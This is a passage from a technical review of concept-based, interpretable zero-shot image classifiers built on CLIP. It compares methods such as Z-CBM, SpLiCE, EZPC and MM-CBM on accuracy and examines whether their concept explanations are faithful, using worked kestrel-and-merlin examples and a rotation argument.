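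$$\min_{\alpha} \sum_c \Big\lVert u_c - \sum_j \alpha_{cj}\, c_j \Big\rVert^2.$$

This is the equation $WC = U$ from the random-word test, solved as closely as the list allows. On CUB, the trained classifier reached 83.3%. Tan and colleagues rebuilt it from random samples of LaBo's concepts, which number about 10,000 for the 200 birds:

| Share of LaBo's concepts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5% | 44.1% |
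| 6% | 61.1% |
| 8% | 64.0% |
| 10% | 80.3% |
| 20% | 82.94% |

Accuracy nearly recovers with 10% of the concepts, or about 1,000. The CLIP model's vectors have 1,024 numbers, so at about this size any varied set of texts could rebuild the classifier, whether or not the texts suit the birds. Some of the concepts clearly don't suit them. For the chuck-will's-widow, a nocturnal bird, LaBo's list includes "small, black and white spider", apparently because the bird's name led GPT-3 to describe a black widow.

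OpenCBM can therefore explain an existing class with new concepts, but for an unseen class it has no trained vector to rebuild.

### Learned prompts

Prompt learning also learns a rule that maps text to weights. All classes share CoOp's learned vectors, so the rule can be applied to any new class name. CoOp uses no concepts, but it has the same weakness. In the 2022 comparison, it was 11 points less accurate than CLIP on novel classes.

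The exact size of that loss depends on the training run. *Generalizable Prompt Learning of CLIP* (Cui, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) lists 67.99% for CoOp on novel classes, about six points below CLIP. Of the 16 prompt-learning methods in its overview, six do worse than CLIP on novel classes and ten do better, the best reaching 77.23%.

*Learning Generalizable Prompt for CLIP with Class Similarity Knowledge* attributes the loss of accuracy on novel classes to trained prompts distorting the similarities between classes. The paper uses ChatGPT-4o to generate 200 more class names per dataset, then trains the prompt to preserve the similarities that hand-written prompts give among all the names. This raised CoOp's accuracy on novel classes from 66.61% to 73.75% without lowering its accuracy on the base classes. The method works by limiting how far training can move the text vectors from their original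 positions in CLIP, and it roughly restores CLIP's own accuracy on novel classes.

Newer methods improve substantially on CoOp. *CAPT* (Shao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) records which classes a model regularly confuses and has a language model describe what those classes share and how they differ. It then uses these descriptions and typical misclassified images in training. CAPT reaches 87.41% on base classes and 80.90% on novel ones.

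Very little of CAPT's accuracy on novel classes comes from its work on confusions, because PromptKD, the method it builds on, already reached 80.73%. PromptKD learns from a larger model using unlabelled images, so its novel classes may not be entirely unseen. Shao and colleagues also tested CAPT with the confused classes and images but without the final module that combines them. Accuracy was 85.23% on base classes but only 65.17% on novel ones, close to CoOp's result. The final module starts partly from CLIP's weights, which may be why adding it restored the accuracy on novel classes.

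All these prompt methods keep the class name in the text, so the encoder still receives a familiar word even when the prompt fits poorly. ALBM lacks this advantage because it omits the class name, and it reached 32.4% on the unseen half of the flower dataset, compared with 82.91% for CAPT.

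## Z-CBM and SpLiCE, which fit concept weights to each image

Prompt learning can handle new classes but doesn't explain its predictions through concepts. Another group of methods, which also relies on class names, does both. For each image, these methods look for phrases whose vectors add up to roughly the image vector, then compare that sum with the vectors of the class names. They train no weights for any class, so a new class needs only a name.

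### Z-CBM in three steps

Yamaguchi, Nishida and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models*, start with a bank of about 5 million phrases. They extracted about 20 million noun phrases from the captions of four image collections, then removed long phrases and near-duplicates. Unlike GPT-3's concept lists, the bank therefore doesn't depend on the list of test classes, though an optional filter removes phrases too similar to the class names.

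Z-CBM first retrieves the 2,048 phrases whose vectors are most similar to the image vector $v$. This limits the explanation to phrases that CLIP associates with the image as a whole, and Yamaguchi and colleagues note that Z-CBM tends to miss details in small regions. Many of the retrieved phrases also mean nearly the same thing.

The second step, a method called the lasso, gives each phrase a coefficient $w_j$. If $c_j$ is the text vector of phrase $j$, the coefficients minimise

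$$\Big\lVert v - \sum_{j} w_j c_j \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|.$$

The first term measures how far the sum of phrases is from the image vector. The second is the same kind of penalty that label-free models use. It makes many coefficients exactly zero, so one phrase can often replace several near-duplicates. On ImageNet, 82% of the coefficients become zero, which leaves about 370 phrases per image. The published explanations show only the few with the largest coefficients. Coefficients can be negative. For example, the explanation for a West Highland white terrier begins with "NOT maltese dog terrier".

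Finally, Z-CBM compares the sum $\hat v = \sum_j w_j c_j$ with the vector $t_k$ of each class name and picks the closest. If $t_k$ has length 1,

$$z_k = \cos(\hat v, t_k) = \frac{1}{\lVert \hat v \rVert} \sum_j w_j\,(c_j \cdot t_k).$$

The coefficients $w_j$ therefore act as concept scores, and the concept weight of phrase $j$ for class $k$ is $c_j \cdot t_k$, the similarity between the phrase and the class name. We can compute this weight for any class with a name. But the explanation lists only the coefficients, which are the same for every class.

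### A kestrel rebuilt from three phrases

Suppose the image vector is $(0.6, 0.8)$, the class names are "kestrel" at $(0.28, 0.96)$ and "merlin" at $(0.96, 0.28)$, and the bank has two phrases, "hooked beak" at $(1, 0)$ and "spotted breast" at $(0, 1)$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the lasso subtracts 0.05 from each number in the image vector, so the coefficients are 0.55 for "hooked beak" and 0.75 for "spotted breast". The weighted sum of the phrase vectors has a cosine of 0.94 with "kestrel" and 0.79 with "merlin", so the classifier predicts "kestrel".

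The explanation would list the spotted breast at 0.75 and the hooked beak at 0.55. Multiplying by the concept weights gives a different picture:

| Phrase | Coefficient | Contribution to kestrel | Contribution to merlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hooked beak | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Spotted breast | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.21 |

The hooked beak counted towards the merlin. Its coefficient is large because the image vector can't be rebuilt without it, whether or not the beak distinguishes the two birds. Anyone could compute the last two columns for a real image using only the text vectors.

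If we add a third phrase, "kestrel on a post", at $(0.6, 0.8)$, the lasso gives it a weight of 0.95 and the other two phrases zero, because one phrase in the right direction incurs a smaller penalty than a combination of two. The cosines barely change, at 0.94 and 0.80, but the explanation becomes "it is a kestrel because it looks like a kestrel on a post". Removing phrases close to the class names would prevent this, but phrases that name a similar class or a broader group would remain. For a photograph of a toy shop, Z-CBM's top five phrases include "hobby store" and "comic store".

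The preference for names over properties also appears in real data. In SpLiCE, an earlier method, most phrases with nonzero coefficients are nouns. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues suggest in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) that a noun can often replace several adjectives, as "lemon" replaces "yellow" and "fruit".

### SpLiCE and its fixed vocabulary

SpLiCE solves nearly the same problem as Z-CBM but uses one vocabulary of 15,000 concepts for all images. After filtering, these are the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of image-text pairs. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes SpLiCE as mainly a method for interpretation, though Bhalla and colleagues also used the rebuilt vectors for zero-shot classification.

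SpLiCE allows no negative coefficients, because most concepts have no clear opposite. CLIP also handles negation badly, since the vectors for a word and for "not" plus that word had an average cosine similarity of 0.87. But CLIP's image and text vectors lie in separate regions of the shared space, a separation called the modality gap, so sums of text vectors without negative coefficients can't reach the images. SpLiCE brings the two groups together by subtracting the average image vector from every image vector and the average concept vector from every concept vector.

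SpLiCE should work if four conditions hold: each image contains few concepts, CLIP's vectors reflect those concepts and not incidental details such as lighting, the concepts combine by addition, and images and texts with the same content get the same vector. Bhalla and colleagues don't expect these to hold exactly. To test whether concepts combine by addition, they placed two ImageNet images in opposite corners of a blank one and compared the combined image's vector with weighted sums of the two original vectors. The best-matching sum had weights of about 0.48 and 0.45. Its cosine similarity to the combined image's vector was 0.76, so addition is a fair approximation.

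With the 5 to 20 concepts per image that SpLiCE normally uses, the rebuilt vectors were often no closer to the originals than sums of random vectors were, but they did much better at zero-shot classification. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this gap to non-semantic information in CLIP's vectors, which words can't express and which isn't needed for classification. Their explanation is plausible, but it also means a short list of concepts accounts for only part of the image vector.

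Short lists also lower accuracy on ImageNet. Bhalla and colleagues point out that one or two words can't easily describe many of its animals, such as the red-breasted merganser. Adding the class names to the vocabulary raised accuracy significantly, but the explanation for an image of a merganser can then be just its class name.

### PCBM-ReD and concepts from the encoder

A vocabulary from captions may lack features that the image encoder represents, so *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) derives concepts from the encoder. Its method, PCBM-ReD, trains a sparse autoencoder on the image vectors of a dataset. The autoencoder learns a large set of directions and rewrites each vector as a combination of a few of them. For each direction, one model describes the 20 images that score highest on it, and a language model proposes concepts that the descriptions share. The language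 model then rates the concepts, and PCBM-ReD discards those that are hard to see, common to many classes or about the background.

PCBM-ReD selects greedily from the remaining concepts, at each step adding the one that most reduces the total reconstruction error over a sample of images. It skips any concept whose vector is a combination of those already chosen. It then represents each image vector as a weighted sum of the selected concepts' text vectors, as SpLiCE does.

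The method prompts the models not to name the species or object, and replaces any class names that still appear with a general word such as "bird". This should prevent most circular explanations, but one of the top concepts for the passion flower is "unique corona structures of Passiflora genus", which contains the flower's Latin name.

PCBM-ReD's zero-shot accuracy averaged 69.73% over 11 datasets, compared with 69.69% for CLIP. On the bird dataset CUB, PCBM-ReD scored 62.03% and CLIP scored 62.19%. PCBM-ReD needed no class labels, but its autoencoder learned from the dataset's training images, so the concepts were chosen to suit the test classes. Representing a class added later might require directions that the autoencoder never learned.

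### How many phrases it takes to match CLIP

Gong et al. and Yamaguchi et al. argue for reconstruction on much the same grounds. A classifier trained on concept scores may learn a different way to separate the classes, so its explanation describes the new classifier rather than the underlying model. If a sum of phrases is close to the image vector, CLIP will treat the two alike, so the phrases explain what CLIP itself used. Yamaguchi et al. illustrate the difference with an image of a West Highland terrier. A label-free model gave its highest weights to "bath robe" and "matching trouser" and predicted "pajamas". Z-CBM, which was not trained on the labels, listed phrases about the dog, its jumper and the sofa, and predicted the breed correctly.

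The argument depends on how close the sum is to the image vector, and a close match takes many phrases:

| Method | Length of image vector | Phrases per image | ImageNet accuracy | CLIP's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpLiCE, long version | 512 | 512 | 55.2% | 55.2% |
| Z-CBM | 512 | about 370 | 62.70% | 61.88% |
| PCBM-ReD | 768 | at least 650 | 72.89% | 72.90% |

In each case, the number of phrases is a large share of the vector's length. The random-word test showed that the meaning of the texts hardly matters when there are this many, so matching CLIP's accuracy is weak evidence that the phrases describe the image. PCBM-ReD's explanations show the top three of at least 650 concepts.

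When SpLiCE uses few enough concepts for people to read, it loses much of CLIP's behaviour. Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) reran it on ImageNet in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* and measured 42.91% accuracy, compared with 61.92% for CLIP. SpLiCE scored 51.33% for preserving CLIP's own predictions, right or wrong.

Peirone and colleagues object to fitting each image separately, since the fit can take shortcuts and ignores how concepts relate across images. Their method, GRACE, learns one function that produces the coefficients for every image. The function is trained to preserve the similarities between images rather than to reproduce each image vector exactly, which the modality gap makes difficult. On ImageNet, GRACE reached 48.04% accuracy and a score of 60.15% for preserving CLIP's predictions. When they applied the same function to flower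 images without further training, accuracy was 32.14%, about half of CLIP's 63.39%. A shared function helps, but it brings back some dependence on the training images.

### Z-CBM's accuracy

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested Z-CBM on 12 datasets with a small CLIP model, where it averaged 54.28%, slightly above zero-shot CLIP's 53.73%. Three other concept classifiers (LaBo, Label-free CBM and CDM) averaged between 74% and 76%, but they had trained on labelled images of the test classes. The 20-point gap comes from that training, not from the concept step. When Z-CBM compared its sums of phrases with the class vectors of a trained linear probe instead of the class names, it reached 78.31%, close to the probe's 78.98%.

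The zero-shot averages for CLIP and Z-CBM are probably both too low. Yamaguchi and colleagues report 24.50% accuracy for CLIP on Caltech-101, a dataset of everyday objects, while Bhalla and colleagues measured 90% on it with a similar model. Yamaguchi and colleagues may have had a problem with the class names. This would affect Z-CBM just as much, so the comparison between the two should still hold.

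Surprisingly, an approximation of the image vector can classify better than the vector itself. Yamaguchi and colleagues explain the gain by the modality gap. Class names are texts, so a sum of text vectors lies closer to them than the image vector does, at about half the distance by their measurements. The gain disappears with stronger models. With SigLIP, using the approximation lowered ImageNet accuracy from 82.27% to 81.74%. On birds, Z-CBM and CLIP both scored about 52%, but Ozdemir and colleagues found Z-CBM and SpLiCE far below CLIP on both seen and unseen birds. They also criticise the computation needed to solve a regression for every image.

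### Testing whether the phrases fit the image

Yamaguchi and colleagues measure concept quality mainly with CLIP-Score, the average similarity between an image and the ten phrases with the largest coefficients. Z-CBM scored 0.775, compared with 0.698 to 0.714 for the three trained classifiers. But Z-CBM chooses its phrases using the same kind of image-text similarity, and picking the 2,048 most similar phrases out of 5 million almost guarantees a high score.

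Ranking the retrieved phrases by similarity alone gave the highest CLIP-Score of any version of Z-CBM (0.812) but an ImageNet accuracy of only 14.66%. When Z-CBM used the same 4,000 or so GPT-3 concepts as the trained classifiers, its CLIP-Score fell to 0.628, below the label-free model's 0.706 and CDM's 0.745. Its lead with the full bank therefore comes from the bank's size. CLIP-Score also ignores the sign of a coefficient, so a phrase marked "NOT" raises the score if it resembles the image.

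A second test measured what share of the label-free model's concepts Z-CBM also found. The average was 85.27%, compared with 58.51% when similarity replaced the lasso. However, the similarity version could use only its top 128 phrases, and the lasso probably kept more. Agreement with the label-free model is also a doubtful standard, given the bath robe example.

Human annotations provide a better test of the concepts. With CUB's 312 concepts as the bank, Z-CBM scored 60.49% for concept accuracy, ahead of CDM (45.61%) and behind a concept bottleneck model trained on the annotations (71.61%). People also generally preferred explanations from reconstruction methods. In Bhalla and colleagues' study, participants found SpLiCE's explanations more relevant to the image and more informative than a label-free model's. In Gong and colleagues' study, 39 volunteers preferred PCBM-ReD's explanations to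 LaBo's overall, but not for food, perhaps because it is hard to describe a cooked dish without naming it.

Yamaguchi and colleagues also tested how changing the phrases affected the predictions. On birds, accuracy fell much faster when they deleted the phrases with the largest coefficients first than when they started with the smallest. This confirms that the prediction depends on the listed phrases, which was already certain because Z-CBM computes the label from their sum. Deleting a phrase that names the bird, such as "kestrel on a post", would lower accuracy more than deleting one that describes it, such as "hooked beak".

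Yamaguchi and colleagues gave Z-CBM up to ten concepts per image from human annotations of the birds and refitted the coefficients. Accuracy rose steadily, but by less than one point overall. The added concepts can change the prediction only by changing the weighted sum of concept vectors, which was already close to the image vector. If CLIP's vector for a kestrel photo is closer to "merlin" than to "kestrel", a better reconstruction of that vector will also be classified as a merlin.

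Editing the coefficients directly has a stronger effect. Bhalla and colleagues set SpLiCE's coefficients for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero on photographs of faces. Zero-shot accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy at classifying gender fell only from 97% to 96%. The edit removed much of the information about glasses but little of the information about gender, so the coefficients reflected the words' meaning, at least for a common object with a clear name.

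## EZPC and MM-CBM, which compute a class's concept weights from its name

Z-CBM can compute concept weights for any class that has a name, but it needs a new regression for every image. EZPC, which Ozdemir and colleagues introduced in 2026, also computes its weights from class names but replaces the regressions with a single matrix for all images and classes.

### One matrix for images and class names

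The matrix $A$ has one column per concept, and each column is as long as CLIP's vectors. For an image with vector $v$ and a class whose name has the text vector $t_k$, EZPC computes

$$s = A^\top v, \qquad w_k = A^\top t_k, \qquad z_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\, s_j.$$

The first product gives the image's concept scores, and the second gives the class's concept weights. Encoding a new class's name with CLIP and multiplying the embedding by $A$ gives a complete row of weights. All rows are computed with the same matrix, so the weights for a zebra class added later are on the same scale as those for the tiger and the horse.

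Using $\Phi$, the matrix whose columns are CLIP's text vectors for the concepts, as $A$ is an obvious choice, but it works poorly. Each weight is then the similarity between a concept and a class name. On a 100-class version of ImageNet with 80 seen classes, accuracy was 1.3% on the seen classes and 0.0% on the unseen ones. A classifier that always named the same seen class would get 1 in 80, or 1.25%, of the seen-class images right, so this one may have given the same answer for nearly every image.

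The likely cause is that CLIP's text vectors all point in roughly the same direction. The average cosine similarity between different concepts on the list is 0.69, even though most of them are largely unrelated. A class name whose vector is close to this shared direction gets high weights for almost every concept, so its total is the highest whatever the image shows.

EZPC therefore starts from $A = \Phi$ and trains the matrix with two losses. With $d$ numbers per vector, $m$ concepts and $B$ images in a batch, they are

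$$L_{\text{match}} = \frac{1}{dm}\sum_{i,j} (A_{ij} - \Phi_{ij})^2, \qquad L_{\text{recon}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{x} \mathrm{KL}(q_x \,\Vert\, p_x), \qquad L = L_{\text{match}} + \lambda L_{\text{recon}}.$$

The matching loss keeps each column close to the text vector of its concept. In the reconstruction loss, $p_x$ contains the class probabilities computed from CLIP's own similarities for image $x$, and $q_x$ contains those computed from EZPC's logits. The KL divergence, $\sum_k q_k \log(q_k/p_k)$, is zero when the two agree. Training uses images and names of the seen classes but no image labels, and it leaves CLIP unchanged.

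Substituting the first two formulas into the third gives

$$z_k = v^\top A A^\top t_k.$$

This is a bilinear score like that of Romera-Paredes and Torr, with $AA^\top$ as the matrix between image and text. They fitted their matrix to labelled images, whereas EZPC's matrix only has to reproduce similarities that CLIP already computes. The identity matrix would do that perfectly for both seen and unseen classes, so EZPC has a much easier task on unseen classes than a method that has to discover new weights.

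### Accuracy with seen and unseen classes competing

Ozdemir and colleagues trained EZPC on 80% of the classes of each dataset and tested it in the generalised setting. All methods used the same small CLIP model. The harmonic means of seen and unseen accuracy, in per cent:

| Method | CUB (birds) | ImageNet | ImageNet, 100 classes | CIFAR-100 | Places365 (scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 47.4 | 53.0 | 69.3 | 40.8 | 36.2 |
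| EZPC | 46.5 | 48.1 | 68.2 | 40.3 | 35.2 |
| Z-CBM | 18.9 | 46.2 | 58.5 | 36.5 | 35.7 |
| SpLiCE | 7.0 | 30.0 | 38.9 | 27.0 | 28.2 |

EZPC stays within about a point of CLIP except on the full ImageNet, where it is about five points behind. It also shows little sign of favouring the classes it trained on. It loses 1.1 points on seen birds and 0.8 on unseen ones, and on the full ImageNet it loses 4.5 points on seen classes and 5.4 on unseen ones. The gap narrows with stronger vision-language models, and is 0.2 points with SigLIP on the 100-class ImageNet.

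Z-CBM's score on birds is surprisingly low, because it matched CLIP in tests by Yamaguchi and colleagues. Part of the difference may be that Ozdemir and colleagues ran Z-CBM with its default settings, which suited a different CLIP model. It is therefore less certain that EZPC beats Z-CBM on birds than that it scores close to CLIP.

A model can match CLIP's overall accuracy and still predict different classes for individual images. EZPC and CLIP agreed on 93% of images from the 100-class ImageNet and 84% of the bird images, but only 72% of images from the full ImageNet. More than a quarter of EZPC's explanations on the full ImageNet are therefore for predictions that CLIP didn't make.

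EZPC may benefit from GPT-3's concept lists, which draw on the names of the unseen classes too. For birds, scenes and CIFAR-100, Ozdemir and colleagues also added ImageNet's 4,751 concepts. A test across datasets removes most of this advantage. They trained the matrix on the 100 ImageNet classes with ImageNet's concepts and applied it to other datasets without further training. Accuracies in per cent:

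| New dataset | Method | New classes only | New classes, ImageNet's competing | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | CLIP | 47.1 | 45.8 | 52.6 |
| CUB | EZPC | 46.1 | 44.8 | 51.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP | 38.7 | 26.6 | 38.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | EZPC | 36.3 | 29.6 | 40.9 |

When EZPC trained on 160 of the 200 bird species, its accuracy averaged about 46.0% over all 200, counting each species equally. The matrix from ImageNet reached 46.1%, so training on birds, with concepts written for birds, made practically no difference to accuracy. This is encouraging for adding classes, but it also suggests that the accuracy comes from copying CLIP's similarities and depends little on having suitable concepts.

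The number of concepts matters more. On the 100-class version, the harmonic mean was 55.8% with 250 concepts drawn at random from ImageNet's list, 67.2% with 1,000, and 68.2% with all 4,751. As with OpenCBM, accuracy levels off once there are about as many concepts as numbers in the image vector (1,024). Ozdemir and colleagues don't report a test with random words, which would show how much the concepts' meaning contributes.

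EZPC is also fast. On one data-centre GPU, processing an image took 5.77 milliseconds with CLIP, 5.90 with EZPC, 339 with SpLiCE and 542 with Z-CBM. The last two figures probably overstate the time those methods need, because most of it was spent on other parts of the code. Finding the coefficients took only 4.5 of SpLiCE's 339 milliseconds and 98 of Z-CBM's 542, and CLIP's own computation added only about six to each.

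### Rotating the concepts

An EZPC explanation lists the concepts with the largest contributions $w_{kj}s_j$. Because these contributions add up exactly to the logit, Ozdemir and colleagues conclude that the explanations are faithful by construction. But many other sets of contributions add up to the same logit.

Let $R$ be an orthogonal matrix, one that rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them, so that $RR^\top$ is the identity. Replacing $A$ by $AR$ gives

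$$v^\top (AR)(AR)^\top t_k = v^\top A\,RR^\top A^\top t_k = v^\top A A^\top t_k.$$

The logits stay the same for every image and class, seen or unseen. But the columns of $A$ change, which changes the score, weight and contribution of each concept.

Two dimensions are enough to show the effect. Suppose the text vectors are $(1, 0)$ for "hooked beak" and $(0, 1)$ for "spotted breast", and $A$ has exactly these columns. The image vector is $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the class names are "kestrel" at $(0.28, 0.96)$ and "merlin" at $(0.96, 0.28)$. Now rotate with

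$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The contributions before and after are:

| Matrix | Class | Hooked beak | Spotted breast | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | Kestrel | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| $A$ | Merlin | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| $AR$ | Kestrel | 0.94 | 0 | 0.94 |
| $AR$ | Merlin | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |

With the first matrix, the model classifies the bird as a kestrel mainly because of its spotted breast, and with the second, entirely because of its hooked beak. Both matrices give the same reconstruction loss because the loss depends on $A$ only through the logits.

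EZPC rescales each column to length 1 after every pass through the training data, but this doesn't remove the problem, since both matrices in the example already have columns of length 1. For ImageNet, $A$ contains $1{,}024 \times 4{,}751$ numbers, or about 4.87 million. Keeping the symmetric matrix $AA^\top$ the same imposes about 525,000 constraints on them, and the column lengths impose another 4,750. If $A$ has full rank, it can still change in more than 4.3 million independent ways without affecting any prediction.

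Researchers encountered the same difficulty earlier with word vectors. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (2019) points out that tests based on cosine similarity can't detect a rotation. *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) scores each coordinate by how closely its main words are related, and finds that the average score over all coordinates is the same after any rotation, so a rotation can make one coordinate easier to interpret only by making others harder to interpret. *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) advises against interpreting the coordinates of learned vectors.

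Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) find in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* that a concept explanation method is guaranteed to recover the true concepts only under strict conditions. They study methods that discover concepts without labels. EZPC instead starts from a list of phrases, but it still needs something that ties each column to its phrase.

### How firmly the matching loss holds the names in place

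Only the matching loss does this during training, although starting from $\Phi$ probably helps too. In the example, the rotation raises the matching loss from zero, so training with both losses would favor the first matrix. The outcome depends on the matching loss's weight relative to the reconstruction loss.

Ozdemir and colleagues varied $\lambda$, the weight of the reconstruction loss. On the 100-class ImageNet, the harmonic mean was 35.8% at $\lambda = 0.01$, 68.2% at 1 and 69.5% at 10. Values above 10 did not raise it further, and at $\lambda = 100$, concepts unrelated to the image appeared among the top contributions. The rotation argument implies this result, because a weak matching loss lets the columns drift away from their phrases without lowering accuracy. They chose $\lambda = 1$ for most datasets and 5 for birds and scenes, partly by looking at the explanations.

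Even at $\lambda = 1$, the columns move a long way. The cosine similarity between a trained column and the text vector of its own concept averaged 0.65 (range 0.56 to 0.82), which is lower than the average of 0.69 between the text vectors of two different concepts. Ozdemir and colleagues take the 0.65 as a sign that the concepts keep their meaning.

The comparison doesn't prove that the columns no longer represent the concepts they are named after, because training may have moved all the columns in a common direction, which would lower every similarity without mixing up the concepts. A better test would be whether each column is closer to its own phrase than to the other phrases, but the paper doesn't report that.

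Some columns do keep their meaning. The images that score highest on "large wings" show birds, and those that score highest on "large buildings" show architecture. Ozdemir and colleagues also measured where in photographs of indigo buntings a concept scores highest. The highest-scoring point for "a blue-gray body" lay on the bird in 96.7% of the images, compared with 1.7% for "a red face". They picked the species and both phrases by hand, so we can't infer from this result how typical such concepts are.

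### The hammock in the sea

The published explanations mix correct and incorrect concepts. For a cardinal, the top concepts include "a red crest on the head" and "a red head", but also "a pack of dholes", which are Asian wild dogs. Those for the American goldfinch include "a yellow throat and breast", but also "chili peppers" and "a checkered or solid red sauce". For a photograph of the sea, EZPC lists "a hammock" and a paddleboard, but neither is in the picture.

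The hammock probably comes from the way EZPC computes weights. A class name's similarity to a concept reflects how closely the words are associated, and people write about hammocks and the sea together. The weight doesn't measure whether photographs of the sea usually contain a hammock. EZPC avoids the source of LaBo's spurious concepts, which was its training images, but takes on the text encoder's associations. The dholes and chili peppers are harder to explain this way. They may come from the drift of the columns, and Ozdemir and colleagues also mention noise in CLIP's vectors and gaps in the concept list.

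The lists also show only a small part of the calculation. In the supplement by Ozdemir and colleagues, the ten largest contributions for a photograph of a keyboard range from 0.028 for "a black or dark-colored square" down to 0.025 for "a watch face", so tiny differences determine the ranking. On average, 490 concepts per image contribute more than 0.01 each, for a total of at least 4.9, while the top ten together contribute about 0.23. The listed concepts therefore account for less than 5% of the positive contributions on average, and negative contributions cancel part of the rest.

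Ozdemir and colleagues tested whether the listed concepts matter by removing the ten largest contributions. This changed 16.9% of the predictions, while removing ten random concepts changed 1.4%. They conclude that CLIP uses these concepts in its decisions. But the logit is a sum, so removing its largest terms must lower it more than removing random ones. The rotated kestrel classifier would also pass the test, since removing "hooked beak" would remove its entire logit. The test confirms that the concepts are ranked by their contribution to the logit, but it doesn't show that a column represents the concept it is named after.

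### MM-CBM, which labels every concept

MM-CBM ties concepts to their names more firmly by giving each concept training labels. It uses two concept layers where EZPC uses one matrix. The image layer turns CLIP's image vector into concept scores, and the text layer turns the vector of a class name, or any other text, into concept weights. CLIP again stays fixed.

The labels for the image layer come from an object detector, as in VLG-CBM. For the text layer, a separate language model compares each text with each concept, and the layer learns to reproduce the pattern of similarities, using the same cubed cosine loss as label-free models. A third loss trains the model to match images with the right texts, with a weight of 0.2 against 0.8 for the two concept losses.

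MM-CBM sets negative scores and weights to zero before it compares image and text. If $I_j$ is the remaining score of concept $j$ and $T_{kj}$ its remaining weight for class $k$, the logit is

$$z_k = e^{\tau}\, \frac{\sum_j I_j\, T_{kj}}{\lVert I \rVert\, \lVert T_k \rVert},$$

where $\tau$ is a trained temperature parameter.

MM-CBM also rules out most rotations by setting negative values to zero. A rotation would turn some positive values negative, and zeroing them would change the logits. Only swapping concepts leaves every logit the same, and the labels determine which concept is which. MM-CBM's explanation is therefore much less arbitrary than EZPC's, to the extent that the labels are right.

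For zero-shot classification, *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* trains both layers on CC12M, a collection of about 12 million captioned web images, with SpLiCE's vocabulary of 15,000 concepts. The model meets the class names of the test datasets only when it has to classify their images. Unlike EZPC's lists, the vocabulary was not written for those classes. The table compares this version with CLIP and with two versions that trained on images from the test datasets' own classes. One of these learned from CLIP's predictions without labels, and the other used labels. All use a large CLIP model, and accuracies are in per cent:

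| Dataset | CLIP | MM-CBM, zero-shot | MM-CBM, unlabelled images of the classes | MM-CBM, labelled images of the classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.2 | 95.3 | 91.7 | 97.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.9 | 75.7 | 73.3 | 84.1 |
| CUB (birds) | 62.3 | 36.3 | 61.7 | 75.0 |
| Food101 | 92.9 | 84.3 | 92.5 | 93.4 |
| Oxford Pets | 93.5 | 76.6 | 88.9 | 91.2 |
| DTD (textures) | 55.3 | 50.2 | 34.7 | 75.6 |
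| ImageNet | 75.3 | 66.1 | 74.7 | 81.9 |

The zero-shot version scores 9.8 points below CLIP on average. It does well on the everyday objects of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but badly on breeds and species, falling 17 points behind on pets and 26 on birds. A version trained with unlabelled bird photographs closes almost the whole gap on CUB, but the birds were then no longer unseen classes. Its training also used the birds' names and presumably a concept list written for them, so it isn't clear whether the photographs, the names or the list helped most.

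The zero-shot version of MM-CBM also beats ALBM's untrained descriptions on all seven datasets. But MM-CBM's text layer receives the class names, which ALBM's descriptions leave out, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that MM-CBM makes better use of concepts.

EZPC's matrix, learned from 100 ImageNet classes, kept 98% of CLIP's accuracy on birds, while MM-CBM kept 58% after training on far more varied images. The two used different CLIP models and concept lists, but their training objectives probably explain much of the difference. EZPC learns to copy CLIP's similarities, which may let its concepts drift from their named meanings. MM-CBM has to fit the detector's labels, so it can't easily use differences between species that the detector can't label.

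### Editing the concepts of MM-CBM

If the image layer's scores mean what their names say, correcting them should improve the predictions. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* tests this by raising the score of every concept that is labelled as present in a test image, by a fixed amount. As a control, it shuffles the link between labels and concepts, so that each image gets the same number of raised scores but for the wrong concepts. Accuracies in per cent:

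| Dataset | No edit | Labelled concepts raised | Shuffled concepts raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.74 | 87.06 | 81.08 |
| CUB | 76.46 | 83.16 | 53.54 |

Both models were trained on labelled images of the test classes, so the result doesn't cover unseen classes. On ImageNet, the edit corrected 41% of the errors and made 2.7% of the correct predictions wrong. Larger edits did more harm, and raising the scores four times as much left accuracy lower than it was before the edit on both datasets.

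The shuffled control shows that it matters which concepts the edit raises. But the labels may reveal the correct class as well as what is in the picture. In training, the detector, like VLG-CBM's, looks only for concepts on the true class's list. If it labelled the test images the same way, every raised concept is one that GPT-3.5 wrote for the correct class. In another of the paper's experiments, deleting all concepts that were not on the true class's list raised ImageNet accuracy from 81.91% to 86.46%, without using any information about the individual photograph beyond its class. Shuffling removes both this hint about the class and the concepts' meaning, so the control can't separate their effects.

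Users can also edit a class's weights, and the examples show errors that arise when a language model supplies them. The model classified a barber chair as a barbershop because of the concept "a customer". The language model had rated "a customer" as more similar to "barbershop" (0.36) than to "barber chair" (0.31), and the text layer learned this difference. Customers appear in pictures of both, so the concept shouldn't favour either. Setting the two weights equal corrected five predictions in a sample of 100 and made two others wrong. In another image, "a sign that says barbershop" counted towards the barbershop class although no sign was visible.

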